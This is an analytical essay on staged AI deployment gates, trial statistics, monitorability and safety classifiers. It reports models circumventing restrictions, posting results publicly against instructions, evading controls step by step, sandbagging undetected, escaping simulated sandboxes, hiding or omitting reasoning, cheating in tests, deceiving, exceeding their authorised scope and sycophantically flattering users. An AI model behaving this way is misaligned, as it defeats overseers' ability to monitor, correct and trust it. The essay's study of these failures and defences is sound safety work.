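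The tiers also fit this example poorly, because Tier 3 forbids public weights and this model's weights are already public. Another school could download it and connect it to its own records without telling anyone. Toh and Jain accept that people will modify weak open models, reasoning that the damage is limited. If so, Tier 3 seems excessive for the tutor. It would make more sense to apply Tier 3 to the school's deployment and leave the model in Tier 1. The school could also have a teacher approve each batch of changes, which would lower autonomy to level 2, although the paper doesn't say which tier level 2 implies.

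Toh and Jain then put a limit on breadth of access:

X ≤ B(C, A, D, S)

X measures how widely a system is deployed, from 0, where nobody has access, to 1, where anyone can download it anonymously. B is the widest access permitted for a system with capability C, autonomy A, domain consequence D and usage/safety S. B must not rise when C, A or D rises, or fall when S improves. It reaches zero at a maximum capability, C_max, above which nobody should build or deploy a system under any terms.

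Toh and Jain's model gives the direction of effects but not their size. They never estimate B, they describe the curves in their safety diagram as illustrative, and they don't explain what values of B between 0 and 1 mean. A regulator who learned that B was 0.3 for the unsupervised tutor would not know whether to allow it in three schools or three thousand.

Even the directions are weaker than they look, because they only require that B not rise. A regulator could satisfy all the conditions by setting B at 1 for every system below C_max. Anyone could then download any system under that ceiling, which is the policy Toh and Jain wrote the paper to oppose.

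In a second version, B is the widest access that keeps expected risk within a limit the regulator sets. Risk depends on capability, autonomy, domain and the strength of control, and wider access raises risk only by weakening control. If a company could control its tutor equally well with a thousand pupils and with ten million, the formula would give the same risk for both. That can't be right for ordinary mistakes, because more use produces more of them.

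### Does more use mean more risk?

For ordinary mistakes, harm grows in proportion to the number of sessions. If a fault hurts someone once in 100,000 sessions, a model with 1,000 sessions a day will hurt three or four people a year, and a model with 10 million sessions a day will hurt a hundred people a day.

The total effect of persuasion also grows with the number of users. A chatbot that shifts one voter in 500 will shift 20 votes among 10,000 users and 100,000 among 50 million. A slant in one model pushes all its users the same way, whereas different people's prejudices may partly cancel out.

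Dependence may grow faster than the number of users, because customers also come to rely on each other's systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine hundreds of millions of people, businesses and government agencies using one model. A single successful attack on it could make many systems across the economy fail, even if the model had no dangerous abilities.

User numbers are a less suitable measure of misuse risk. Heim and Koessler say they track it to some extent, since a larger group is more likely to include someone malicious. Suppose one person in a million is both able and willing to use a model for a catastrophic attack. The chance that at least one such person is among N randomly chosen users is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^N. With 1,000 users this is 0.1 percent, with a million it is 63 percent, and with 10 million it is over 99.99 percent. Going from 10 million users to 100 million then adds almost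 nothing to the chance that an attacker has access, so a threshold of 25 or 45 million would come far too late.

Attackers also seek out access rather than appearing at random among users, so an open sign-up page with 1,000 places may be riskier than a million accounts at vetted companies. The number of users hardly matters when one bad output is enough to cause harm. A California bill, SB 1000, would remove the million-user minimum from the state's transparency law and cover all generative systems, according to a California State Assembly analysis. That makes sense for fake videos, since a tool with 5,000 users can make a convincing one.

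User thresholds completely miss the risks from some uses inside the company that built the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the examples of a developer quietly using a powerful model to trade on financial markets, and of a badly aligned model helping to build its successors or monitoring the company's own security. A few agents with broad permissions could do great damage before the model had any outside users. Heim and Koessler add that thieves could steal the model before release, a risk that user thresholds also miss. China's companion rules probably don't cover internal use at all.

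Ball's draft sensibly uses different thresholds for different requirements. The number of users determines who must publish a behaviour specification, which is mostly about ordinary use and children. The catastrophic-risk rules apply to developers that have spent a billion dollars on AI research and development over 36 months, regardless of how many users they have. Those developers would have to publish a safety framework that covers internal use and describes any staged access, such as a limited preview that widens once the model meets set criteria.

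### Matching the measure to the harm

| Harm | What to count |
|---|---|
| Mistakes in ordinary use | Sessions, tasks or hours |
| Persuasion | Monthly users in the country concerned |
| Emotional or developmental harm to children | Users who are minors, and hours per child |
| Failure of systems that rely on the model | Customers that could not switch within a set time |
| A catastrophic attack by one user | Who can reach the dangerous ability, and how well the developer has vetted them |
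| Damage by an unsupervised agent | Permissions and domain, for every agent |
| Damage during internal use | The same, from the first day of use inside the company |
| Harm from copies that nobody can recall | Whether the weights are public |

Reducing this table to a single number would hide something important, but a developer can borrow Toh and Jain's highest-axis rule and require a new decision when any one measure crosses its limit. The power company's engineer would then have needed approval before connecting the model to the grid, even though the developer still had only 1,000 users. This rule adds decisions and paperwork, so it makes sense to drop the measures that don't apply. For a recipe chatbot with no tools and no business customers, counting sessions is probably enough.

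## Setting the stages and the tests between them

Once a developer knows what to count, it has to decide how big each step should be and what evidence would justify taking it. A plan such as "1,000 users first, then everybody if it goes well" doesn't settle either question. If the 1,000 users mostly ask for recipes, the trial could go well without showing whether the model is safe to connect to a bank's payment system.

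The 2026 Singapore Consensus comes closest to a shared view of what a gate should involve. It grew out of a meeting that May, with contributions from more than 100 people at AI companies, government institutes, universities and campaign groups. In its companion report on AI agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) set out a principle called "validated deployment". Under this principle, whoever releases an agent should match the tests and release conditions to how independently it works, how sensitive its domain is and how much it can do. They should also have clear criteria for updating or withdrawing the agent, and keep reassessing it while people use it. Outside evaluators should check the results in realistic settings.

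The principle contains no thresholds, and the number of users isn't among its three factors, although the report cites a Chinese framework that does grade systems by scale of deployment. Bengio and colleagues concede that testing and deployment have fewer established practices than other parts of an agent's lifecycle. A developer applying the principle therefore has to set the stages and thresholds itself.

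### Six stages

This sequence runs from a few dozen employees to public weights.

| Stage | Evidence needed to enter | What to watch | What sends the model back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited internal use | Passes in tests of behaviour and dangerous abilities; an isolated environment; a working off switch | Whole sessions, from start to finish | Any serious action that the user did not authorise |
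| Broad internal use | No unexplained serious incident so far; a monitor that catches planted incidents | Every session in which the model uses tools | A new kind of failure, or work that the monitor doesn't cover |
| Outside testers | The developer's own tests, with results the testers can see | What determined attackers can get the model to do | A repeatable way past the safeguards against severe harm |
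| Vetted users | Repairs for the testers' serious findings, and a retest; a rehearsed return to the old model | Incidents per session, for each kind of customer | More incidents than a limit set beforehand |
| General hosted access | Enough use by people who resemble the public; monitoring that can handle the volume | Incident rates, complaints, and customers who couldn't switch | A rate above the limit, or a severe incident with no quick remedy |
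| Open weights | A tolerable worst case with every safeguard removed | Public reports of misuse | Nothing can |

Going back means returning to the previous stage's limits, or to the previous model, until the developer can explain what happened. The order of the stages is debatable. If a model could do serious damage inside the company, it would be wise to give outside testers access before most of the staff get it. A small update to a recipe chatbot probably doesn't need six stages.

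One model can also be at several stages at once. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the general public in September 2026 but limited its advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue were to get access next. This approach makes sense when only some of a model's abilities are dangerous and the developer can separate them from the rest.

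### The gate before internal use

GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity. With the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI therefore required GPT-6 Astra to pass "blocking alignment evaluations" and go through a period of restricted use before staff could use it widely as a coding agent, according to the company's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend, and a blocking one stops the next step if the model fails. Monitors watched all work in which Astra used tools and could alert a person to stop it. OpenAI paused any work that didn't yet have these protections. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, calls the arrangement a "mandatory alignment-evaluation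 gate" in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*.

Astra did well in the alignment tests that OpenAI has described. In one test, models were given very hard or impossible hacking exercises but could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to cheat in 56 percent of runs, while Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra was flagged for more serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

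These numbers are encouraging, but they only compare Astra with Sol, and half as many flags as Sol had could still be too many. An outsider can't tell from this comparison what score would have stopped Astra's release. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

A gate that tests a model against outside attackers should require it to withstand every attempt the attacker is allowed, since one success may be all an attacker needs. OpenAI's system card includes a test scored this way, along with simple refusal rates. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in the cybersecurity jailbreak tests, against 59 percent for Sol, but attackers can try again. If each attempt against Astra had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker making ten attempts would have a 59 percent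 chance of succeeding at least once. (OpenAI has other safeguards behind the refusals, so this isn't an estimate of real attacks.)

Open weights need further tests, because the people who download the model can retrain it. Bengio and colleagues want developers to test for the worst misuse they can produce, including by deliberate retraining, before they publish anything. They say filtering dangerous material out of the training data is currently the hardest safeguard to remove afterwards. Months of trouble-free hosted use are good evidence about ordinary mistakes, but weak evidence about what somebody could do with the weights and a few weeks of effort.

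### The long-running model

The best evidence for starting with limited internal use comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). It describes a model that OpenAI built to work on its own for very long periods, and which had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. Once staff began using the model for other work, it did things that the company's tests had missed. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes found a way around it. In one case, it posted results on a public website although its instructions were to share them only inside the company. In another, it evaded a control through a series of steps that each looked acceptable, so the evasion was visible only in the whole sequence.

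OpenAI paused access and made four changes. It built new tests from the incidents and trained the model to retain its instructions during long sessions, which it had been bad at. It added a monitor that follows the whole session instead of judging one action at a time, and that can pause the work until the user reviews it. It also gave users a better view of what the model was doing.

Then OpenAI replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than the old ones, and OpenAI judged all the actions they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access. When it published its account on 20 July 2026, it had seen no serious evasion for several weeks.

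This is roughly how an early stage should work. More tests of the old kind probably would not have found the problem, since they were designed for models that work for much shorter periods.

The replay probably overstates how well the new safeguards work, because OpenAI designed them with those same incidents in mind. A fairer test would use failures the designers had never seen. OpenAI does report that improving on the new tests led to safer behaviour in real use, which is some reassurance.

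The public post also shows that an internal stage can have external effects. OpenAI took the post down quickly, but other people working on the same public challenge had already copied the method. One later entry, from Anthropic's Opus 4.7, credited the OpenAI model's work. A better recipe for training small language models harmed nobody, but OpenAI couldn't have recalled something more dangerous either.

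### What a clean trial proves

OpenAI doesn't say how many sessions took place during its several quiet weeks, and that number matters a great deal. Suppose twenty partner companies each run 500 sessions a day for 14 days, or 140,000 sessions in total, and nobody reports an incident. How high could the true incident rate still be?

If each session has a chance r of an incident, the chance that n independent sessions are all clean is (1 − r)^n. Setting this to 5 percent gives

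r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, a trial this clean would happen less than 5 percent of the time, so 3/n serves as a 95 percent upper bound.

With no incidents in 140,000 sessions, the upper bound on the incident rate is about one in 47,000. If the model is then released to the public and handles 100 million sessions a day, that bound allows up to about 2,100 incidents a day. The true number could be zero, but the trial is too small to show that. Lowering the bound to one incident a day would require 300 million sessions without an incident, which would take the twenty partners 82 years.

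The same reasoning gives a limit on the next stage. Let k be the number of incidents that the developer could tolerate in that stage, and d the share of incidents that somebody detects. If people notice only half of the incidents, a clean record is weaker evidence, and the bound on the true rate rises to 3/(d × n). The number of sessions in the next stage, N, should then satisfy

N ≤ k × d × n / 3

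Here are some invented values, all starting from the 140,000 clean sessions.

| Harm | Tolerable incidents (k) | Share detected (d) | Most sessions in the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user loses a few minutes' work | 3,000 | 0.5 | 70 million |
| An agent deletes a file that has a backup | 60 | 0.5 | 1.4 million |
| One customer sees another's private data | 2 | 0.9 | 84,000 |
| A catastrophic attack | 0.001 | 1 | 47 |

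(A k of 0.001 means that the developer would accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of the attack during the stage.)

If k × d is less than 3, the next stage has to be smaller than the total use so far. For the mild harms in the first two rows, a two-week trial justifies a big expansion. For the attack, the formula gives a next stage of 47 sessions after 140,000, which makes no sense as a release plan, so the developer needs some other kind of evidence.

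Evidence from clean stages accumulates, so a patient developer can still expand deployment considerably. Suppose the developer can tolerate 30 mild incidents per stage and detects half of them. Each new stage could then have five times as many sessions as all the earlier ones together. With two-week stages that all stay clean, the developer could reach 100 million sessions a day after 12 weeks. With the figures in the catastrophic row, reaching that level would take about 2,000 years.

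A trial can still be useful if it detects a few incidents. The 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 with one incident and 10.5 with five. For a common fault, the developer can measure the rate directly. If 1,400 of the 140,000 sessions contain a clumsy answer, the public will see clumsy answers in about 1 percent of sessions, and the developer can decide whether that rate is acceptable.

For harms that must never happen, the developer needs other grounds for expanding deployment. It might show that the model lacks the ability to cause the harm, that skilled attackers failed to get past the safeguards, or that the model has no permission to take the harmful action. An agent that can't reach the grid's control software won't cause a blackout through it, however many sessions it runs.

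### When early users are different

The calculation assumes that the sessions are independent, that the model stays the same, that the harm shows up during the trial and, above all, that early users resemble later ones. The last assumption is usually false because developers pick their early users, and vetted partners tend to be competent organisations with something to lose.

A model might sometimes give dangerous advice to people in acute distress. If such people account for 1 percent of the public's sessions but only 0.01 percent of the partners', because the partners are mostly software firms, the trial includes just 14 relevant sessions. Even if all 14 went well, the true failure rate in such conversations could be 19 percent. At public scale, that would be about 190,000 failures a day, roughly ninety times the upper bound from the overall calculation.

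Adding more software firms to the pilot would barely help. The developer could instead recruit early users who resemble the groups it wants to admit next, and require a minimum number of sessions from each group. It could also admit only groups it has already tested, such as adults before teenagers. Bengio and colleagues recommend studying effects on mental health through real-world trials with a cautious, graduated rollout, as in medicine. Deliberate misuse is even harder to test for, because people who plan an attack don't volunteer for the pilot.

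Sessions at the same company aren't independent either. If a fault depends on how a company has set up its software, all 7,000 of its sessions will go wrong or none will. The trial then amounts to 20 observations, and as many as 14 percent of companies could have the fault.

When a developer changes the model, the trial should start over, at least for any harm the change could affect. A developer that makes a small fix after each failed fortnight and tries again could eventually pass by chance. If a faulty model has a 5 percent chance of a clean fortnight and the fixes do nothing, ten fortnights give a 40 percent chance of at least one clean result. So the developer should keep the failed trials on the record and explain why each fix should have worked.

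### The GPT-4o update

Even a large trial will mislead if it measures the wrong thing. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and made it noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the fairly elaborate review that the update had gone through. The automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test, which compares results from users given different versions, seemed to like it. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone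 and style and didn't explicitly flag sycophancy.

OpenAI went with the numbers despite the testers' unease. It began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday it began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

A bigger A/B test probably wouldn't have helped, because people often enjoy flattery and the fault itself could raise the score. In the formula, the share of incidents detected was close to zero for sycophancy, and no amount of use can make up for that. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, so user approval helped shape the model and was then taken as evidence that the model was fine. OpenAI believes the added ratings helped weaken the signal that had been holding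 sycophancy in check.

The testers' vague discomfort was better evidence than it looked because it came from a different source. A sensible rule would let an unexplained worry from an experienced tester delay a launch for a few days, but not indefinitely, while somebody works out its cause and builds a test. A week's delay to a personality update would have done very little harm.

OpenAI drew similar conclusions. Before the update, it had mostly limited the tests that could block a launch to harm by malicious users, and had used tests for problems such as deception and hallucination (confidently stating falsehoods) mainly to track progress. It promised to treat these problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even on qualitative evidence and even when the A/B results looked good. It also planned an "alpha" phase for some updates, in which volunteers would try the model and comment before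 launch.

The update was easy to withdraw because the old version still existed and few people had built anything on the new one in the four days it was available. It had gone from a small test to everyone in two days, with no intermediate stage where a wider range of users could complain. OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle and hadn't announced it. Afterwards, OpenAI concluded that there is no such thing as a small launch, which is a good reason to apply gates to updates as well as to new models.

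### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI blocked the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because of how the model behaved. On 28 September it confirmed a Wall Street Journal report of the decision. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of staying within its authorised scope and one of reporting what it had done.

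A gate that never stops a release is hard to distinguish from a formality, so OpenAI's decision to give up a launch that was only weeks away is some evidence that its gate is more than that. But Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, thinks a company should not be making this decision alone.

The decision also deprived customers of little. GPT-6 Astra had been on general release for less than four weeks, so they lost only the improvement from 6 to 6.1. In the cost test given earlier, B was probably small. The choice would have been harder if OpenAI had had nothing comparable on sale, or if a rival had just released something much better.

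A gate that requires each new model to be no worse than the last is simple, gives the developer a baseline from the start, and stops behaviour from getting slightly worse with every release. But it works only if the last model was acceptable and people will use the new one in much the same way. If the new model fails as often per task but does ten times as many tasks, or gains access to customers' bank accounts, the harm goes up.

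Such comparisons also need many tests. If the old model oversteps its authority in 20 of 1,000 tests and the new one in 25, the difference could easily be chance. With 200 and 250 failures out of 10,000, it probably isn't. And if a developer compares two equally good models on forty measures, the new one will look worse on some of them by luck. So the developer should decide which tests can block a launch, and how large a decline would block it, before seeing the results, because otherwise it can always find a reason to launch or not to.

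### Models that are harder to monitor

All of these gates depend on somebody noticing when a model misbehaves. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Developers commonly have a second model review the first one's actions, its chain of thought (the reasoning text it writes while it works), or both.

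In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, reported that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. They work at AISI, which tests leading models before release. The Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) gives some of the results:

- Without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best figure for earlier models was about six minutes.
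- Recent models are better at leaving things out of their written reasoning when testers tell them to, although they still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.
- When testers told models to try to get out of a weak simulated enclosure, Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm in 45 percent of the runs in which it tried. The figure for earlier models was below 15 percent.

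The 45 percent figure is less alarming than it looks, partly because it excludes the 64 percent of runs in which the model refused to try. Across all runs, the model got out unnoticed about 16 percent of the time. AISI was also testing a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor could see the model's actions but not its reasoning. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. The tests measured what models can do when told to, not how often they do it in ordinary use.

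The most direct consequence for a gate is a lower d, the share of incidents the monitor notices. If d falls from 85 to 55 percent, the same clean trial justifies a next stage about a third smaller. This is inconvenient but manageable, as long as the developer knows that d has fallen.

The developer can estimate d by planting incidents in the logs and counting how many the monitor flags. By the rule of three, a monitor that catches all of 30 planted incidents could still be missing nearly 10 percent of that kind. Planted incidents may also be easier to spot than real ones, particularly if the model is hiding what it does. The developer should therefore estimate d separately for each kind of harm, so that a high score on clumsy mistakes doesn't mask a low one on concealment.

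Testers can't rely on a model to report its own cheating. When AISI looked for cheating in cybersecurity tests, the models didn't reliably admit to it, and they described what they had done as wrong in fewer than half of cases, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI's counts of cheating are lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some.

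A harder problem is that the model may behave differently when it suspects a test. In 96 percent of runs in one pre-release evaluation, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being tested. OpenAI has found that its agents write noticeably less reasoning when told a monitor is watching. The developer can run more sessions to make up for the weaker evidence from a lower d, but if the model behaves well only when it thinks someone is checking, the extra sessions will all give the same misleading result.

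Specialists don't agree on how much this undermines the tests. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, published in May 2026, draws on interviews with 25 experts, who disagreed about whether "honeypots", staged temptations to misbehave, provide meaningful evidence at all. OpenAI's cheating test, in which Astra never cheated, is a honeypot. The result is still useful, since Sol failed the same test more than half the time, but it would be more useful with evidence that Astra hadn't recognised the test.

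OpenAI's overview reports that Astra's behaviour had improved but its monitorability had decreased. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform in evaluations on purpose, it could do so without detection, and it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors on certain sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden inside innocent-looking text, and Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions in its alignment tests. But a model's failure to do something dangerous in a test is weaker evidence once the model is known to be able to fail on purpose. OpenAI, as quoted in the AI newsletter Transformer, writes that Astra's control over its chain of thought (CoT) "reduces the trustworthiness of CoT for detecting model alignment".

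AISI thinks monitoring still works well when the misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning, although it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. Developers should make monitorability a separate condition at each gate, with a minimum d for each serious kind of harm. A model that falls below a minimum should stay at its current stage even if it has had fewer recorded incidents than its predecessor, because it could have fewer either by misbehaving less or by hiding its misbehaviour better.

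## Limiting what the system can do and who can use it

When only some of a model's abilities are dangerous, as with GPT-6 Astra, a developer can release the model with those abilities blocked and offer them only to people it has vetted. If nearly all the danger comes from hacking, for example, novelists and accountants can use the new model while the developer is still deciding which security firms to trust with its hacking abilities.

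### The main controls

Some controls last after a developer publishes the weights, but most don't.

| Control | Example | If the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out an ability | Filtering virology papers out of the training data | Mostly survives, though others can train the ability back in |
| Offering a smaller model | The first GPT-2 release | Survives |
| Trained refusals | The model declines to write malware | Others can remove them cheaply |
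| Safety classifiers | A second system blocks the request for malware | Lost, because users can run the model without them |
| Sending risky requests to a weaker model | An older model answers the request | Lost |
| Rate limits | 100 requests an hour per account | Lost |
| Restricted permissions | An agent can read files but not delete them | Each user decides |

Filtering training data and keeping the model small are the most durable controls, but both are crude. A developer that filters out virology can't restore it for a vaccine laboratory without training a second model. A smaller model is worse at everything, which was Shevlane's complaint about GPT-2. Developers can also try to remove an ability after training, but this is less dependable than never teaching it, because further training may bring it back.

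Classifiers, rerouting, rate limits and permissions all work from outside the model, so the developer can change them quickly, for one customer or for everybody. This makes them the most useful controls for correcting a mistake after release, but the developer loses them if it publishes the weights.

Each control works better against some harms than others. A limit of 100 requests an hour would badly hamper someone sending a million fraudulent emails, but it would not stop someone who needs only one dangerous answer.

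A hosted model's abilities can also spread even if no one publishes its weights. In distillation, a rival collects a model's answers in bulk and trains its own model on them. Anthropic reports large-scale attempts to do this to its Claude models and warns that others could release the resulting models without adequate safeguards.

When a model goes from vetted users to the public, its refusals and classifiers usually have to become stricter, because the developer knows much less about who is asking. The developer can relax them later, as it gets better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

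### Capability and permission

A company that deploys a capable agent also has to decide how much authority to give it. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring what an agent can do (C) separately from what the company allows it to do (A). Most of the researchers work at ExxonMobil's technology and engineering company.

| Level | Capability (C) | Permission (A) |
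|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognises patterns, or returns a result when called | Does one small task each time a person calls it |
| 2 | Reasons well enough to advise people | Gives advice, while people carry out every action |
| 3 | Plans and uses tools to finish a task that people define | Acts under supervision, with approval or a way to undo or limit mistakes |
| 4 | Plans and completes open-ended work from a goal | Pursues a goal within fixed limits, with no approval of single steps |
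| 5 | Runs a whole operation and adapts to changes | Makes its own decisions under policies that people set beforehand |

A reviewer first scores the agent's capability, which sets the highest permission level it could have. A C4 agent, for example, can go up to A4. The reviewer then decides whether the risk at that level is acceptable and, if it isn't, tries a lower one. If the risk is too high even at A1, the company should redesign the system before using it.

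One of ExxonMobil's own systems repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. When told to "find and fix data gaps", it locates a gap, reads the logs to work out the cause and starts a repair job. Zheng and colleagues rate this as C4, but the company runs the system at A3, with a person approving important actions, because a bad repair could corrupt data that other systems use.

The same C4 system could also run at A2, recommending repairs for engineers to carry out. A company could start there, move up to A3 once it has a reliable way to undo bad repairs, and return to A2 if conditions change. The company doesn't have to reassess the system's capability each time, because only the system's permission has changed.

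A second system, rated C3, advises engineers on oil wells. It stays at A2 because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down the well.

The separation is useful because it stops a better model from gaining more authority by default. A firm that replaces a C3 agent with a C4 one can keep the new agent at A2 until there is a reason to change. But the firm has to enforce the limit in software. An agent that has the password to the repair system stays at A2 only as long as it follows instructions, and OpenAI's long-running model sometimes worked around its restrictions.

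Moving back down may also be harder than the framework suggests. At A2, people do the repairs. If the company moved those engineers to other jobs during two good years at A3, it can change the setting in a minute but may need months to find people who can do the repairs. A company that wants to be able to return to A2 should probably have its staff do some repairs by hand every month.

The rule that a system's capability limits its permissions is odd for simple systems. A basic spam filter is C1, so the rule limits it to A1. But the filter sorts mail all day without anyone calling it for each message, which A1 doesn't allow. Zheng and colleagues accept that a weak system can have more freedom within a tight scope, but their rule prevents this.

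Neither scale counts users, so a developer would need a limit on scope as well as a permission level.

### One model, two products

In June 2026 Anthropic used safety classifiers to offer one model, a successor to Claude Mythos Preview, as two products. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June with strong safeguards. The organisations that already had Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing could use the same model with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, under the name Claude Mythos 5.

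The classifiers check each request to Fable 5 for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts at distillation. If they detect any of these, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic reported at launch that more than 95 percent of sessions involved no such switch, and that Fable performed essentially as well as Mythos in those sessions.

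That average is of little use to a security researcher. If 3 percent of sessions are about security and the classifiers interrupt all of them, the overall rate is only 3 percent, but the people in those sessions hardly get to use the new model. Biologists had a similar problem, because Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8.

The safeguards did well in early tests. Fable 5 made no progress on a set of hacking tasks when the switch to Opus was turned off and nobody was trying to evade the classifiers. Anthropic also offered rewards to outside testers, who spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. But AISI made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out such jailbreaks, and aims to make them slow and expensive enough that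 it can catch them before anyone uses them widely.

A week before the launch, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards robust enough for a general release. In the month before launch, Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards, and it made up for imprecise classifiers by blocking a great deal of harmless work, which helps explain how it could launch so soon after that statement.

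Pairing Fable with Mythos let the public use the model's coding and writing abilities while software firms kept their head start on its hacking abilities. A single access rule for the whole model would have forced Anthropic to delay public access or shorten that head start. But Fable still has the dangerous abilities, so the arrangement depends on the classifiers and on checks of who can use Mythos, and neither would restrict someone who stole the model's weights.

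### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin". The classifiers block clearly harmful requests, such as one for a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as a request to find vulnerabilities, which might be for defence. The margin extends the block to requests that look benign but have a small chance of being harmful. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much wider than at any earlier launch.

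With the margin, the classifiers miss fewer harmful requests, because a request has to look clearly safe to get through. The margin also limits the harm from minor jailbreaks, because a user who finds one will often get only answers that fall within the margin, which are unlikely to help an attacker.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 of every million requests are harmful. With a narrow margin, the classifiers catch 95 of them and block 0.1 percent of the harmless requests, or about 1,000. With a wide margin, they catch 99 and block 2 percent, or about 20,000. The wide margin therefore blocks about 4,750 more harmless requests for each extra harmful one it catches. If every wrongful block wastes five minutes, that is about 400 hours of people's time, which is far too much to prevent one clumsy phishing email but very little to prevent an attack on a city's water supply.

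Sending blocked requests to a weaker model reduces the time users lose to a wide margin. If the answer from Opus 4.8 is nearly good enough, and the user loses half a minute instead of five minutes, the total loss falls to about 40 hours. But the older model has to be weak at the tasks the block is meant to prevent. When Fable 5.2 blocks a request about cybersecurity, Opus 4.8 still answers it, as Pogorelec reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), even though Anthropic has newer models. One of them, Opus 5.5, rediscovered 81.3 percent of 1,829 known vulnerabilities with its safeguards off, compared with 89.6 percent for Mythos 5.2. Switching to a model that close to the best one would defeat the purpose unless the substitute had safeguards of its own.

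Anthropic has both widened and narrowed the margin since launch. After a reported jailbreak led the US government to force Fable 5 off the market in June, the company trained a new classifier that blocks that technique more than 99 percent of the time. It also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

Later versions relaxed these safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, users of its coding tool could expect about 60 percent fewer interruptions from the cybersecurity safeguards than with Fable 5, partly because Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities, though not to build exploits for them. Pogorelec reports that in early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60 percent fewer cybersecurity requests and about 40 percent fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1. If the two cybersecurity figures are comparable, Fable 5.2's cybersecurity safeguards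 interrupt users about a sixth as often as Fable 5's did.

Anthropic says the safeguards on 5.2 are as robust as those on 5.1. That is possible if the classifiers have become better at telling attackers from programmers. But the number of blocks also falls when a developer permits more kinds of requests, as Anthropic did with vulnerability hunting, and the count alone doesn't show which change caused the drop. A developer that wants to relax a classifier should therefore have to report how many harmful test requests the classifier misses before and after the change, as well as how many fewer legitimate users it blocks.

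### Scoring jailbreaks

Since some jailbreaks are almost inevitable, a developer has to decide which ones justify narrowing a release. Anthropic is drafting a common standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The June proposal scores each jailbreak on four criteria:

- capability gain, or how far it takes the user beyond tools that are already widely available;
- breadth, or how many different offensive tasks it works for;
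- ease of weaponisation, or how little skill and effort it takes to turn it into an attack;
- discoverability, or how easily someone else could get hold of it.

Capability gain and breadth describe what an attacker would get from a jailbreak, while ease and discoverability describe how soon it might become a problem. Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary defences as soon as it confirms that a jailbreak is among the most severe, such as one that somebody is already using to devastate a power grid.

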